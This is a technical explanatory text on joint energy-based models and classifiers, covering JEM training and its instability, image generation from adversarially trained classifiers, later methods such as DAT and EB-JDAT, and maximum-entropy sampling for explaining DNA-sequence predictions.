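Drawing samples from the model takes most of the computation in training. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced, starts each Markov chain at a training example, runs it briefly and treats the output as a sample. This saves time, but short chains may never reach regions that are probable under the model but far from the data, and training then leaves the energy there too low. Tijmen Tieleman's persistent version (2008) continues the same chains from one update to the next. Du and Mordatch's replay buffer extends this idea to many stored outputs. Many papers now call all these methods contrastive divergence.

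### Splitting the joint likelihood

JEM models images and labels together, and its log probability has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y∣x) + log p(x)

The first part is the ordinary classification objective, which needs no samples. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore computed it exactly and used the approximate sampler only for the second part. One update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy.
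2. Draw starting images from the replay buffer, which holds 10,000 earlier outputs, or occasionally from noise.
3. Run the sampler for 20 steps on E(x), the energy that combines all the logits.
4. Add the average energy of the real images to the cross-entropy, and subtract the average energy of the generated ones.
5. Update the weights and return the generated images to the buffer.

With x⁻ for a generated image, the loss is

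L = −log p(y∣x) + E(x) − E(x⁻) = E(x, y) − E(x⁻)

The combined loss simplifies because cross-entropy equals E(x, y) − E(x), so the two E(x) terms cancel. Cross-entropy only requires the correct logit to exceed the others. The combined loss also pushes the correct logit up on real images, while the generated images stop the network from raising its logits everywhere.

The way the joint likelihood is split affects accuracy. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on log p(x∣y) + log p(y) instead, which has a separate unknown partition function for each class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%. They also found that choosing a class first and then sampling an image for it gave better-looking samples but lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 91.2%.

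### JEM's results in 2019

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.8 | none | none |
| JEM | 92.9 | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| Du and Mordatch's energy model | 49.1 | 8.3 | 37.9 |
| Glow | 67.6 | 3.92 | 48.9 |
| SNGAN (images only) | none | 8.59 | 25.5 |

JEM was the first of these hybrid models to come close to an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. Most of the remaining gap arises because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a standard component that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Removing it from the ordinary classifier raises the error from 4.2% to 6.4%, which leaves only about 0.7 points of the gap to joint training.

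The Inception score of 8.76 overstates the quality of a typical sample. To get it, Grathwohl and colleagues pooled five replay buffers from late in training and kept only the 10% of images with the highest p(y∣x). This selection raised the score from about 7.8, because the Inception score is higher for images that a classifier can identify confidently. The score also depended on the software, with another implementation giving 7.13 instead of 8.76. Du and Mordatch had already warned that Langevin sampling inflates Inception scores and urged researchers to compare FID instead. JEM's FID was much worse than SNGAN's and slightly worse than that of Du and Mordatch's model.

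When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked JEM's generated images by log p(x), the top 100 were all cars. Within each class, the images with the highest values showed a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds such as forests. Images with high p(y∣x) tended to show clearly centred objects. High density in JEM therefore partly reflects how plain an image is. Diffusion models similarly assign their highest densities to blank and cartoon-like images.

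JEM's calibration results were more encouraging. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence (20 bins here), weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier with the same architecture reached 74.2% accuracy but was badly overconfident, while JEM reached 72.2% and was almost perfectly calibrated. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10 because both networks were well calibrated.

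JEM can also learn from unlabelled images, since log p(x) needs no labels. Grathwohl and colleagues kept labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the rest without them. This improved calibration noticeably but, to their surprise, did not improve accuracy.

### Why training collapses

The networks behind these results regularly diverged during training. Grathwohl and colleagues traced the failures to occasional images in the replay buffer with higher energy than fresh noise. These images produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than other images did. Clipping the gradients or energies and ignoring unusual images either failed to stabilise training or made the network worse, so they usually restarted training from a saved copy with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they doubled the number of sampling steps to 40.

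Bad samples are dangerous because the difference E(x) − E(x⁻) in the loss has no lower limit, so the network can keep reducing its loss by raising the energy of generated images. Normally the sampler then finds new images with low energy. If it can't find them fast enough, the gap between the two energies can keep growing without limit.

Knopov's four runs collapsed even though they took 40 steps from the beginning. In the two runs with logs of the collapse, the average LogSumExp of the generated images dropped from about 0.3 to −37 and −38, while that of real images fell only to about −1. Accuracy stayed above 99.5% on the training images but fell to between 12% and 24% on the test images. The largest gradient norm, which had been at most 32 in normal epochs after the first, jumped to more than 75,000. These figures suggest that the generated images caused the collapse, but Knopov had not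 kept the records needed to identify which image triggered it.

Even before collapse, the learned energy varied between training runs. Knopov's two networks trained with the original sampler differed only in their random seed. In one, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.42 after 45 passes through the data to 0.57 after 105, then fell to 0.50 after 115. In the other, it rose from 0.34 to 0.61. Grathwohl and colleagues' figure of 0.67 came from a single run. Training on the input distribution gives E(x) a meaning that cross-entropy does not, but its ranking of unfamiliar images can still depend on the random seed.

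Later methods changed different parts of the procedure. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, kept each sample close to the previous one and started chains from a distribution estimated from the training data rather than from noise. The new starting points also let them restore batch normalisation. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) attributes JEM's shortfalls in accuracy and image quality to an unusually sharp energy landscape. Its method smooths the landscape and uses altered copies of the training images only for classification, so the network no longer models the alterations as if they were data. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* balances the contributions of real and generated examples to each update. Other researchers replaced Langevin sampling with the attacks used in adversarial training.

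### Changing the weight on the input distribution

JEM also makes possible a controlled experiment on what generative training does to a classifier. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used it to ask which kind of training makes a network's responses more like human vision. Earlier comparisons had usually set a generative network against a classifier with a different architecture, size or training set. They kept these fixed and changed only the weight α in the objective

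(1 − α) log p(y∣x) + α c log p(x)

which training maximises. The factor c is the length of the classification gradient divided by that of the generative gradient, and training recomputes it at every update. At α = 0.5 the two terms therefore pull equally hard on the weights, and at α = 0.3 the generative pull is 43% as strong as the other. Without this correction, the two gradients can differ by orders of magnitude.

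They trained 11 networks, with α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for each of three kinds of data: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and rendered surfaces. The sampler took 20 steps with about as little noise as JEM's, so it too was far from a proper sampler at T = 1. They then compared the networks with people on six tests:

| Test | Human behaviour to match | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original | 0.6 |
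| Gloss | How glossy a rendered surface looks | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | How people's labels for CIFAR-10 images are spread | 0.8 |
| Altered images | Which distorted pictures people get wrong | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape and texture | Whether shape or texture decides the label | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Important regions | Which parts of a picture people find informative | 0.3 |

An intermediate value of α did best on every test, but some of these results are less impressive than they sound. At α = 1 the training ignores labels, so the network's classification layer keeps its random starting values and the network cannot do well on tests that require a category. In the shape test, the preference for shape kept rising with α, but an intermediate value did best because the comparison with people also counts accuracy.

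The gloss and similarity tests are more informative because they can use the network's internal features. For gloss, Storrs and colleagues found in 2021 that an unsupervised generative network predicted human ratings better than a supervised classifier, and took this as evidence for generative learning. With the architecture fixed, the result reversed, and the network at α = 0 beat the one at α = 1. The network at α = 0.5 beat both, as well as the two types of network in the 2021 study. For similarity, the network at α = 0.6 scored highest at choosing the closer patch and nearly matched the best ordinary classifier at predicting which differences people notice, with 57.5% against 58.4%.

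Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that the best α depends on how much a task involves categories and how much it involves the detail of the input. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

### Langevin steps and shape

The shape test uses pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, and the best mixed networks chose it about 70% of the time. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute the networks' result to the combination of two training objectives. A classifier can often identify an object from a patch of texture, but a model of whole images must also give high probability to parts that fit together.

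They then ran Langevin steps on the images, keeping the weights fixed, and classified the results. These steps increased the share of decisions based on shape when α was 0.3 or more, but had a negligible effect at α = 0. Images from networks with a small α drifted towards texture.

This is roughly what we would expect, because cross-entropy does not fix the common shift of the logits. At α = 0 the sampler can still follow an energy gradient, but training did not require more coherent images to have lower energy. So if samples from an ordinary classifier lack a clear shape, we can't conclude that the classifier ignores shape. It may use shape to tell cats from elephants and still have an energy that does not depend on whether an image contains a whole animal. Well-formed samples from a mixed network also don't show what an ordinary classifier has learned, because the shapes may come from the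 generative term.

The experiment is limited evidence about sampling because it used short runs that began at a real picture and followed the energy of all the logits together. Long chains, or chains that follow one class's logit, might behave differently. The steps also weakened fine texture, so blurring may explain part of the gain. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Wolff and others that blurring the inputs to an ordinary classifier partly reproduces the shape preference of generative models. Running the shape test on equally blurred pictures would help separate the effect of sampling from that of blurring.

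The ImageNet networks also worked on compressed codes from a separately trained autoencoder instead of pixels. A baseline that used the autoencoder alone did worse than the mixed networks, so the codes don't explain the main results. But the autoencoder's decoder turns the refined codes back into pictures and may add some realism of its own. Most of the tests used only two random seeds per value of α, and the uncertainty test used three.

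### Joint models of tables

Tabular data allow a more direct test of sampling from a classifier that never learned the input distribution. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) used 29 datasets, five with more than 12,000 rows and 24 with at most 2,000. In one experiment they sampled from the logits of TabPFN and TabICL, two large pretrained classifiers that label new rows after reading labelled rows from the same table. They started the chains from random values, then updated numerical columns with Langevin steps and categorical columns with Gibbs sampling.

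They measured realism by how hard it was for another classifier to tell generated rows from real ones, where a value near 1 means it could not tell them apart. They also trained a classifier on the generated rows and measured its AUROC on real ones, which shows whether the generated labels fit the generated features.

| Source of rows | Realism, large tables | Realism, small tables | Label test, large tables | Label test, small tables |
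|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each column drawn independently | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| TabPFN's logits | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.753 | 0.799 |
| TabICL's logits | 0.001 | 0.181 | 0.707 | 0.815 |
| TabICL, predicting one column at a time | 0.645 | 0.883 | 0.840 | 0.833 |
| Real rows | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

The rows drawn from the logits were even easier to detect as synthetic than rows whose columns were independent. But a second classifier trained on these rows and their labels still learned a good deal about real data. We would expect this pattern if training on labels determines p(y∣x) but leaves p(x) unconstrained. The chains may also have been too short. When d'Hondt and colleagues started TabPFN's chains from slightly altered training rows, realism on the small tables rose to 0.63, but the outputs stayed very close to the original rows.

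They also trained small joint energy-based models on the same tables. One followed JEM's procedure but matched the noise to the step size, so it sampled at T = 1. The other replaced the sampler in training with energy discrepancy, which adds noise to a real row, adds noise again to get several alternatives, and trains the network to give the real row a lower energy than the alternatives. With four alternatives per row, energy discrepancy needed about a hundredth of the computation of 20-step Langevin training on the large tables.

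Both models generated more realistic rows than those generated from the pretrained classifiers' logits, though the networks differ too much for a controlled comparison. Realism was 0.48 for Langevin training and 0.59 for energy discrepancy on the small tables, but only 0.10 and 0.16 on the large ones.

The effect on classification was mixed. d'Hondt and colleagues compared both models with the same network trained on labels alone:

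| Training | Accuracy, large tables | Calibration error, large tables | Accuracy, small tables | Calibration error, small tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.853 | 0.019 | 0.822 | 0.146 |
| With Langevin sampling | 0.827 | 0.042 | 0.832 | 0.077 |
| With energy discrepancy | 0.854 | 0.015 | 0.829 | 0.121 |

On small tables, learning the input distribution improved calibration, as JEM's results on images had suggested it would. But none of these networks used early stopping or weight decay, the usual protections against overfitting, which might have given some of the same benefit with less computation. On large tables, Langevin training made both accuracy and calibration worse.

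The energy-based models were not the best joint model at any computing budget. On small tables with a moderate budget, TabICL did at least as well as every pair of a separate classifier and generator. In all other cases, a pair did at least as well as the best joint model. On large tables with a small budget, the best pair combined XGBoost, a fast method based on decision trees, with a probabilistic circuit, a model whose structure allows exact sampling without MCMC.

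## Why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images

Grathwohl and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient for "car". An adversarially trained classifier produced images with more structure than an ordinary classifier did. This is surprising because adversarial training uses only labelled images and includes no term for the distribution of inputs.

An adversarial attack makes a small change δ to an image x that raises the classifier's loss L as much as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the altered images:

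min_θ ⟨ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ⟩

θ stands for the weights, ε is the largest change allowed, and the angle brackets denote an average over the training images. No formula gives the inner maximum, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps up the gradient of the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds ε. An ordinary update to the weights then lowers the loss on the altered image, using the correct label y. Researchers call a classifier trained this way robust.

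### Images from one robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images with an adversarially trained standard ResNet-50, without a separate generative model. For each class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the training images and drew a starting image from it. They took 60 gradient steps to lower the loss for that class. The steps added no noise, so all the variety within a class came from the starting images. They also used the classifier's gradients to fill in missing patches, increase the resolution of small images, turn horses into zebras and make sketches look like photographs.

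On CIFAR-10 the images had an Inception score of 7.5, against 9.22 for BigGAN, a leading generative adversarial network of the time. On ImageNet the robust classifier had a better Inception score, 259 against 233, but a much worse FID, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their samples "are essentially adversarial examples". Such examples often fool other classifiers too, which inflates the Inception score.

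Generation also moves images much further from their starting point than the attacks in training do. On CIFAR-10, the training attacks could move an image by at most 0.5, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. Generation could move it by up to 30, which is 60 times as far. An explanation based on how the classifier behaves near real images therefore has to account for why generation still works far beyond the range of the training attacks.

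### Low, flat energy around real images

Zhu and colleagues explain the generated images in terms of energy. Cross-entropy equals E(x, y) − E(x), so an attack can raise it by raising E(x, y), the energy of the image with its correct label. The training update then lowers the energy at the attacked image. After many rounds, the real image is in a wide region of low, nearly flat energy, where a search that lowers energy step by step can end.

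JEM's training achieves a similar result by raising the energy of generated images instead. Ordinary training does neither. Zhu and colleagues plotted an ordinarily trained classifier's energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph and found that it changed sharply and was lowest some way from the photograph, so moving toward lower energy would lead away from the real image.

Their measurements during adversarial training showed that the attacks raised E(x, y) and each update lowered it. The explanation requires both effects, but we would expect them from any procedure that alternately raises and lowers a loss containing E(x, y). *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful measurement, the average energy difference between a photograph and its attacked version. This difference was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one,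 so the energy is flatter after adversarial training. But it was 5.93 for JEM, which has a better FID than the robust classifier in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, so flatness near the data can't be the only thing that matters.

If generation works because training lowers the energy of points near the data, random noise should also work, though less efficiently, because a random direction raises the energy less than an attack does. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on images with three levels of added noise. With the most noise (24/255), the classifiers generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. With a medium amount, the shape of a ship was visible, and with the least (8/255), objects were hard to make out. The three classifiers were almost equally accurate. This is good evidence that attacks are not essential, although the images were compared by eye.

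However, this explanation has a gap. Like ordinary training, adversarial training does not constrain the common shift g(x) of the logits, because the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which the shift does not affect. Adversarial training makes log p(y∣x) high and flat around real images, but allows E(x, y) to have any shape. Flat predictions imply flat energies only if something else, such as weight decay, makes the logits sum to zero.

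Lowering the full loss lowers E(x, y) and raises E(x), which makes the image less probable under JEM's marginal. Zhu and colleagues also tried lowering E(x, y) alone during generation, and ten pictures of ships looked better. They then built a training method, JEAT, that attacks E(x, y) directly and adds JEM's log p(x) term, estimated with SGLD samples.

| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | JEM | JEAT |
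|---|---|---|---|
| Inception score | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.80 |
| FID (lower is better) | 60.90 | 38.40 | 38.24 |

JEAT's accuracy was 85.16%, falling to 30.55% under attack, compared with 6.11% for JEM under the same attack. The rise in Inception score from 7.50 to 8.80 is weak support for the explanation, because JEAT includes JEM's generative term, its images are hardly better than JEM's, and the 7.50 comes from a different architecture.

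### Attacks as a substitute for samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, start from the joint likelihood that JEM maximises. Its gradient with respect to the weights raises the logits of real pairs (x, y) and lowers those of pairs (x̂, ŷ) drawn from the model. They add and subtract the logit of a mixed pair, the sampled image x̂ with the real label y:

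⟨∇s_y(x) − ∇s_y(x̂)⟩ + ⟨∇s_y(x̂) − ∇s_ŷ(x̂)⟩

Averaging the second bracket over ŷ gives ∇log p(y∣x̂). This is the adversarial training update if x̂ is an attacked image, and the ordinary cross-entropy update if x̂ is an unaltered training image. On this account, both kinds of training approximate the joint likelihood, but only adversarial training uses images outside the data.

An attacked image is a plausible substitute for a sample because raising E(x, y) − E(x) also tends to lower E(x). Suppose an image has logits (3, 0), with the first class correct, and an attack changes them to (2, 3). E(x, y) rises from −3 to −2, while E(x) falls from −3.05 to −3.31. The attacked image is therefore less probable with its correct label but more probable overall. Zhu and colleagues focus on the rise in E(x, y), while Wang and colleagues focus on the fall in E(x).

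The correspondence is loose. In the formula, x̂ is drawn from the model's whole distribution and does not depend on y, whereas an attacked image is a slight alteration of a particular photograph with label y. Adversarial training also leaves out the first bracket, which compares logits at two different inputs. That comparison would determine the shift g(x), since the second bracket depends only on predictions. Wang and colleagues point to a variant called TRADES that penalises differences between the predictions for x and x̂, but two inputs can have the same predictions and very different logits.

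Their account suggests ways to improve generation without retraining. They took the CIFAR-10 network that Santurkar's team had used and changed the quantity that each step tries to raise:

| Quantity raised | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| s_y(x) + E(x), which is log p(y∣x) | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| s_y(x) | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| s_y(x) − E(x) | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The order is as predicted, but the FIDs differ by less than a point. The top row uses the same network and objective as the original work, yet its Inception score is 9.26 instead of 7.5. The details of the sampling procedure and the evaluation evidently matter more than the treatment of E(x). The result also weakens the case for JEAT, since the old network could already achieve an Inception score above 8.80.

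### Dual Adversarial Training

Newer methods use attacks in the generative part of training as well. Dual Adversarial Training, or DAT, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, replaces JEM's SGLD sampler with PGD. To make a generated image x⁻, it takes a photograph from an unrelated collection, picks a label at random, and raises that label's logit for up to T steps without noise. The loss is

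−log p(y∣x_adv) − log σ(−E(x)) − log[1 − σ(−E(x⁻))]

where x_adv is an attacked training image and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The last two terms train the network to tell real images from generated ones, with σ(−E(x)) as its probability that x is real.

This loss addresses the instability of JEM, which can lower its loss without limit by widening the energy gap between real and generated images. In DAT, the gradient that lowers a real image's energy has a weight of 1 − σ(−E(x)), which fades to zero once the energy is very low. The gradient that raises a generated image's energy similarly fades once that energy is very high. The adversarial attacks in the classification term also help by keeping the logits from changing too steeply with the input. When Yin, Zhang and colleagues removed those attacks on ImageNet, the gradients exploded, while no run that kept them diverged.

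Training starts from a robust classifier and then adds the generative terms. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks.

| Data and network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 72.16 | 47.78 | 23.59 |
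| | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76 | 45.94 | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.91 | 39.96 | 15.12 |
| | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31 | 39.96 | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.25 | 33.38 | 44.46 |
| | DAT, T = 110 | 75.78 | 56.40 | 3.29 |

DAT's FID of 3.29 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels is a large advance for a classifier that also generates images. It beats the diffusion model LDM-4-G, which scores 3.60, and generates images about five times as fast. Larger specialised generators still do better, with the best in the comparison scoring 1.73. The jump in ConvNeXt's robust accuracy is partly an artefact, because its original training defended against a different type of attack from the one in the test.

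Improving image quality lowers classification accuracy. On ResNet-50, raising T from 15 to 30 improves the FID to 5.28 but lowers accuracy to 55.96%. The network is also overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If a robust classifier already exists, the extra computation is modest. The generative stage for ConvNeXt took 20 hours on eight MI300 accelerators.

### EB-JDAT

EB-JDAT, the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeps the SGLD sampler and models real images, attacked images and labels together. It factors their joint probability into p(x), p(x̃∣x) and p(y∣x̃, x), where x̃ is an attacked version of x. To model p(x̃∣x), it searches near each real image for a point of high energy and reduces the energy difference between the two. This directly constrains how energy differs between inputs, which ordinary adversarial training does not do.

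On CIFAR-10, the best version of EB-JDAT reached 90.39% accuracy, 66.30% robust accuracy and an FID of 27.42. The robust accuracy can't be compared with DAT's, because the attacks used here limit the change to each pixel value, while DAT's limit the total change. Training took about 67 hours on one 3090 graphics card. Adversarial training with a million extra images from a diffusion model gives slightly lower robust accuracy, 63.35%, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that it would take 1,438 hours. But EB-JDAT remains hard to train on complex data, and its largest test used only 100 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels.

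They also trained a version of the method with some of its terms removed:

| Terms in training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of attacked images | 88.95 | 62.96 | 173.53 |
| The same, plus the energy difference | 89.84 | 64.69 | 42.57 |
| The same, plus generated images | 90.37 | 64.61 | 39.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement in FID comes from the energy difference, as we would expect if the free shift g(x) were the main obstacle. But the run without the energy difference collapsed after 41 passes, and its FID may depend heavily on the starting images. Jiang and colleagues report that the same WEAT network, which is also robust, has an FID of 30.74 with its own starting images and 177.92 with Jiang and colleagues' images.

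### Support or density

Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* (2022), studied a classifier that separates real images from attacked outside images, much as DAT's generative terms do. They concluded that its energy captures the support of the data (the set of inputs that can occur, however rarely) but not the density.

The proof is short. Let D(x) = σ(−E(x)) be the probability the classifier gives to x being real, and let m be its highest value anywhere. A perfect attack turns every outside image into one where D equals m. The classifier tries to maximise

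⟨log D(x)⟩ + log(1 − m) ≤ log m + log(1 − m) ≤ −log 4

where the average is over real images. It reaches the upper limit only if D(x) = m = ½ on all of them, which means that E(x) = 0 for common and rare images alike. If three images make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, maximum likelihood would give them energies of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, up to a constant. Here all three get zero.

The reason is that the attack's objective has no entropy term to spread its images out. Dai and Du show that if a generator is trained to minimise average energy minus the entropy of its outputs, the optimal generator samples from the Gibbs distribution at T = 1, and training can then recover the true density. If we multiply the entropy by T, the optimal generator samples at temperature T instead. An attack minimises only the energy, which corresponds to T = 0.

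Yin, Li and Rohde's result only requires D to be at most ½ outside the support, so a classifier that outputs ½ for every input reaches the same optimum. Training against a perfect attack therefore need not raise the energy of unrealistic images. Real attacks stop after a set number of steps, often before they reach anything realistic, and the classifier can learn to reject what they produce. The network probably learns where the data's support ends because the attack's search is limited.

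A measurement by Zhu and colleagues is also more consistent with a flat energy than with a learned density. They compared the gradient of the network's log-density with that of the data by averaging, over real images, ½|∇E|² minus the sum of E's second derivatives. Lower values are better, and the results were 6.97 for ordinary training, 2.83 for adversarial training, 0.330 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. They took 0.023 as a sign of a close match. But a constant energy would give zero, and the correct energy for a smooth density gives a negative number (−0.5 for a one-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1). Flattening the energy could therefore account for the entire improvement from 6.97 to 0.023.

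### Where the images come from

Yin, Zhang and colleagues extend the result to DAT and prove that, under ideal conditions, each logit equals log p(y∣x) on the support. The Gibbs distribution for "starfish" would then weight each possible photograph only by how clearly it shows a starfish. They accept that such a network can't distinguish common images from rare ones, but argue that a limited number of PGD steps "behaves like a sampler in practice", since different starting images produce varied, realistic images.

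The results are varied, but they are not samples from a Gibbs distribution the network defines. The same starting image and label always give the same output, because the steps contain no noise. The number of steps, 33 for the CIFAR-10 network in the table, is the one that gave the best images in a search, whereas a converged chain would not need to stop at a particular time. The results also depend on the starting images. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026), the conference version of the work, reports an FID of 7.57 when DAT starts from real photographs and 13.72 when it starts from noise. The photographs also leave traces in the backgrounds. The outputs follow the distribution of the starting images after a fixed transformation, as they do for short chains in other energy-based models.

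The realism of the generated images is also a poor guide to a network's accuracy. With adversarial training alone, a wide ResNet was more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50 (71.25% against 64.91%), but its images had a worse FID (37.33 against 15.12). ConvNeXt was more accurate still, recognising more than three quarters of the test images, but following its gradient did not improve the FID of the starting photographs. The best number of steps was zero, so the 44.46 in the table is the FID of the unaltered photographs.

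The changes made during generation are more informative than the final image because they show what raises the network's confidence in a class from a given starting point. For example, Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn zebras into horses with a classifier trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The translation failed, and they suspected that the network associated "horse" with blue sky. Changing the sky in real photographs of horses and zebras would test this.

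## Explaining one prediction by sampling inputs the network treats alike

Images drawn from the "horse" unit can show what raises the score for horses in general, but people often want to know why a network gave a particular answer for a particular input. For example, a biologist may want to know which letters in a 101-letter DNA sequence led a network to predict that a certain protein binds to it. *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks* (Finnegan and Song, 2017) proposed sampling other sequences that produce nearly the same activations inside the network as the original. The letters that stay fixed across the samples are the ones that matter for the prediction.

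### An energy centred on one input

Let x₀ be the sequence to explain, and let Φ(x) be the activations that a sequence x produces in the penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs. The energy of x is the distance d(x₀, x) between Φ(x₀) and Φ(x), and the samples come from

p(x) = exp(−β d(x₀, x) + μN(x)) / Z

where β is 1/T and N(x) is the number of Gs and Cs in the sequence. The term μN(x) supplies the reference distribution, which draws every letter independently. If G and C make up a fraction c of the genome, then

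μ = log(c/(1 − c))

In yeast, c is 38% and μ is −0.49, so replacing an A with a G makes a sequence 0.61 times as probable under the reference. By the maximum entropy argument, p is the distribution closest to the reference among those with a given average distance from x₀.

Searching for the input with the lowest energy would explain nothing, because it would return x₀, which is at distance zero from itself. The useful information is in how the samples differ from x₀.

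The distance gives more weight to units that affect the prediction more:

d(x₀, x) = √( Σᵢ Wᵢ² (Φᵢ(x₀) − Φᵢ(x))² )

With more than two classes, the user picks a class k to compare with the predicted class, numbered 0. Then Wᵢ = w₀ᵢ − wₖᵢ, where wₖᵢ is the last-layer weight from unit i to class k. Multiplying Wᵢ by the change in unit i's activation gives that unit's contribution to the change in log[p(0∣x)/p(k∣x)]. With n units, the log ratio can change by at most √n times the distance. But two sequences with the same log ratio can be far apart, because the contributions of different units can cancel in the ratio but not in the distance. The samples therefore preserve both the prediction and the pattern of activations behind it.

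### Shifting the logits

Classification training leaves the common shift of the logits free, which undermines explanations based on a single logit. Suppose we add a number vᵢ to the weight from unit i to every class. Every logit then increases by the same function, g(x) = Σᵢ vᵢΦᵢ(x), and the predictions stay the same. In the multiclass distance, vᵢ cancels:

(w₀ᵢ + vᵢ) − (wₖᵢ + vᵢ) = w₀ᵢ − wₖᵢ

So the distance and the samples don't change either. We could also add new penultimate units to produce a more complicated shift. Each would have the same weight to every class, so its Wᵢ would be zero and it would not affect the distance.

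For two classes, Finnegan and Song used Wᵢ = w₀ᵢ instead. This works if the network has a single output, since there is no second logit to shift. If the network has two outputs, adding vᵢ to both w₀ᵢ and w₁ᵢ leaves the predictions unchanged but changes Wᵢ to w₀ᵢ + vᵢ. Choosing vᵢ = −w₀ᵢ makes every Wᵢ zero, so all sequences are at distance zero from x₀, the samples follow the reference distribution, and no letter seems to matter. Using w₀ᵢ − w₁ᵢ for two outputs would avoid the problem.

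Two of their three experiments used networks with two outputs. They trained the nucleosome network by stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, which should have shrunk w₀ᵢ + w₁ᵢ towards zero. When this sum is zero, w₀ᵢ − w₁ᵢ equals 2w₀ᵢ, and the two formulas differ only by a factor that rescaling β can remove. They trained the network for CTCF, a DNA-binding protein, with a different optimiser, AdaDelta, so its random starting weights may have influenced the distances.

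### Choosing β and running the chain

At β = 0 the samples carry no information about x₀, and at very large β they all reproduce its activations exactly. Training does not determine which value in between to use, so Finnegan and Song chose one for each problem. For the smallest networks, they solved exp(−βD) = 0.4 for each input, where D is the larger of 1 and the distance to the input's nearest neighbour, and averaged the resulting β over all inputs. For CTCF, they looked at samples for a few sequences and took the smallest β that fixed the letters at the most important positions. For nucleosomes, they took the largest β that still let every position vary.

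The last two rules call for opposite choices because a binding site is a short run of essential letters, while nucleosome signals are spread thinly over the whole sequence. Whether a position looks fixed therefore depends partly on a β chosen by eye. Sampling at several values of β helps, since positions that become fixed at a low β matter more than those that become fixed only at a high one.

The sampler is plain Metropolis. It starts at x₀, and each proposal changes the letter at one random position.

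| Setting | XOR rule | CTCF | Nucleosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per sequence | 2 | 101 | 201 |
| β | at most 0.92 | 400 | 40 |
| Chains per input | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Proposals per chain | 100 | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a chain mixes poorly and stays close to x₀, it keeps many of x₀'s letters, which then look important even when they aren't. The 100 CTCF chains all start from the same sequence, so agreement among them would not rule out this error.

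### A rule that no single letter can explain

Finnegan and Song first tested the method on sequences of two letters, labelled by an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. A sequence belongs to class 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its first letter is A or T, or its second letter is G. Eight of the 16 possible sequences qualify: AA, AC, AT, TA, TC, TT, CG and GG. Finnegan and Song trained 300 small networks, found 46 that classified all 16 sequences correctly, and picked 30 of those at random.

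They compared their samples with two methods that give each letter an importance score. A saliency map uses the gradient of the output to estimate how much each letter contributes. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and divides the difference in output among the letters. For the inputs AA and GG, both methods scored the same letter as evidence for class 1 in some networks and against it in others, although all 30 networks implement the same rule. A single score per letter describes this rule poorly, because a final G puts a sequence in class 1 after C or G but in class 0 after A or T.

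The samples recovered the rule in almost every network. Samples for GG were mostly GG and CG, and samples for AA were mostly the six sequences that begin with A or T and don't end in G. Both groups belong to the same class, but the samples rarely mixed them, which suggests that the hidden units respond differently to the two ways of satisfying the rule.

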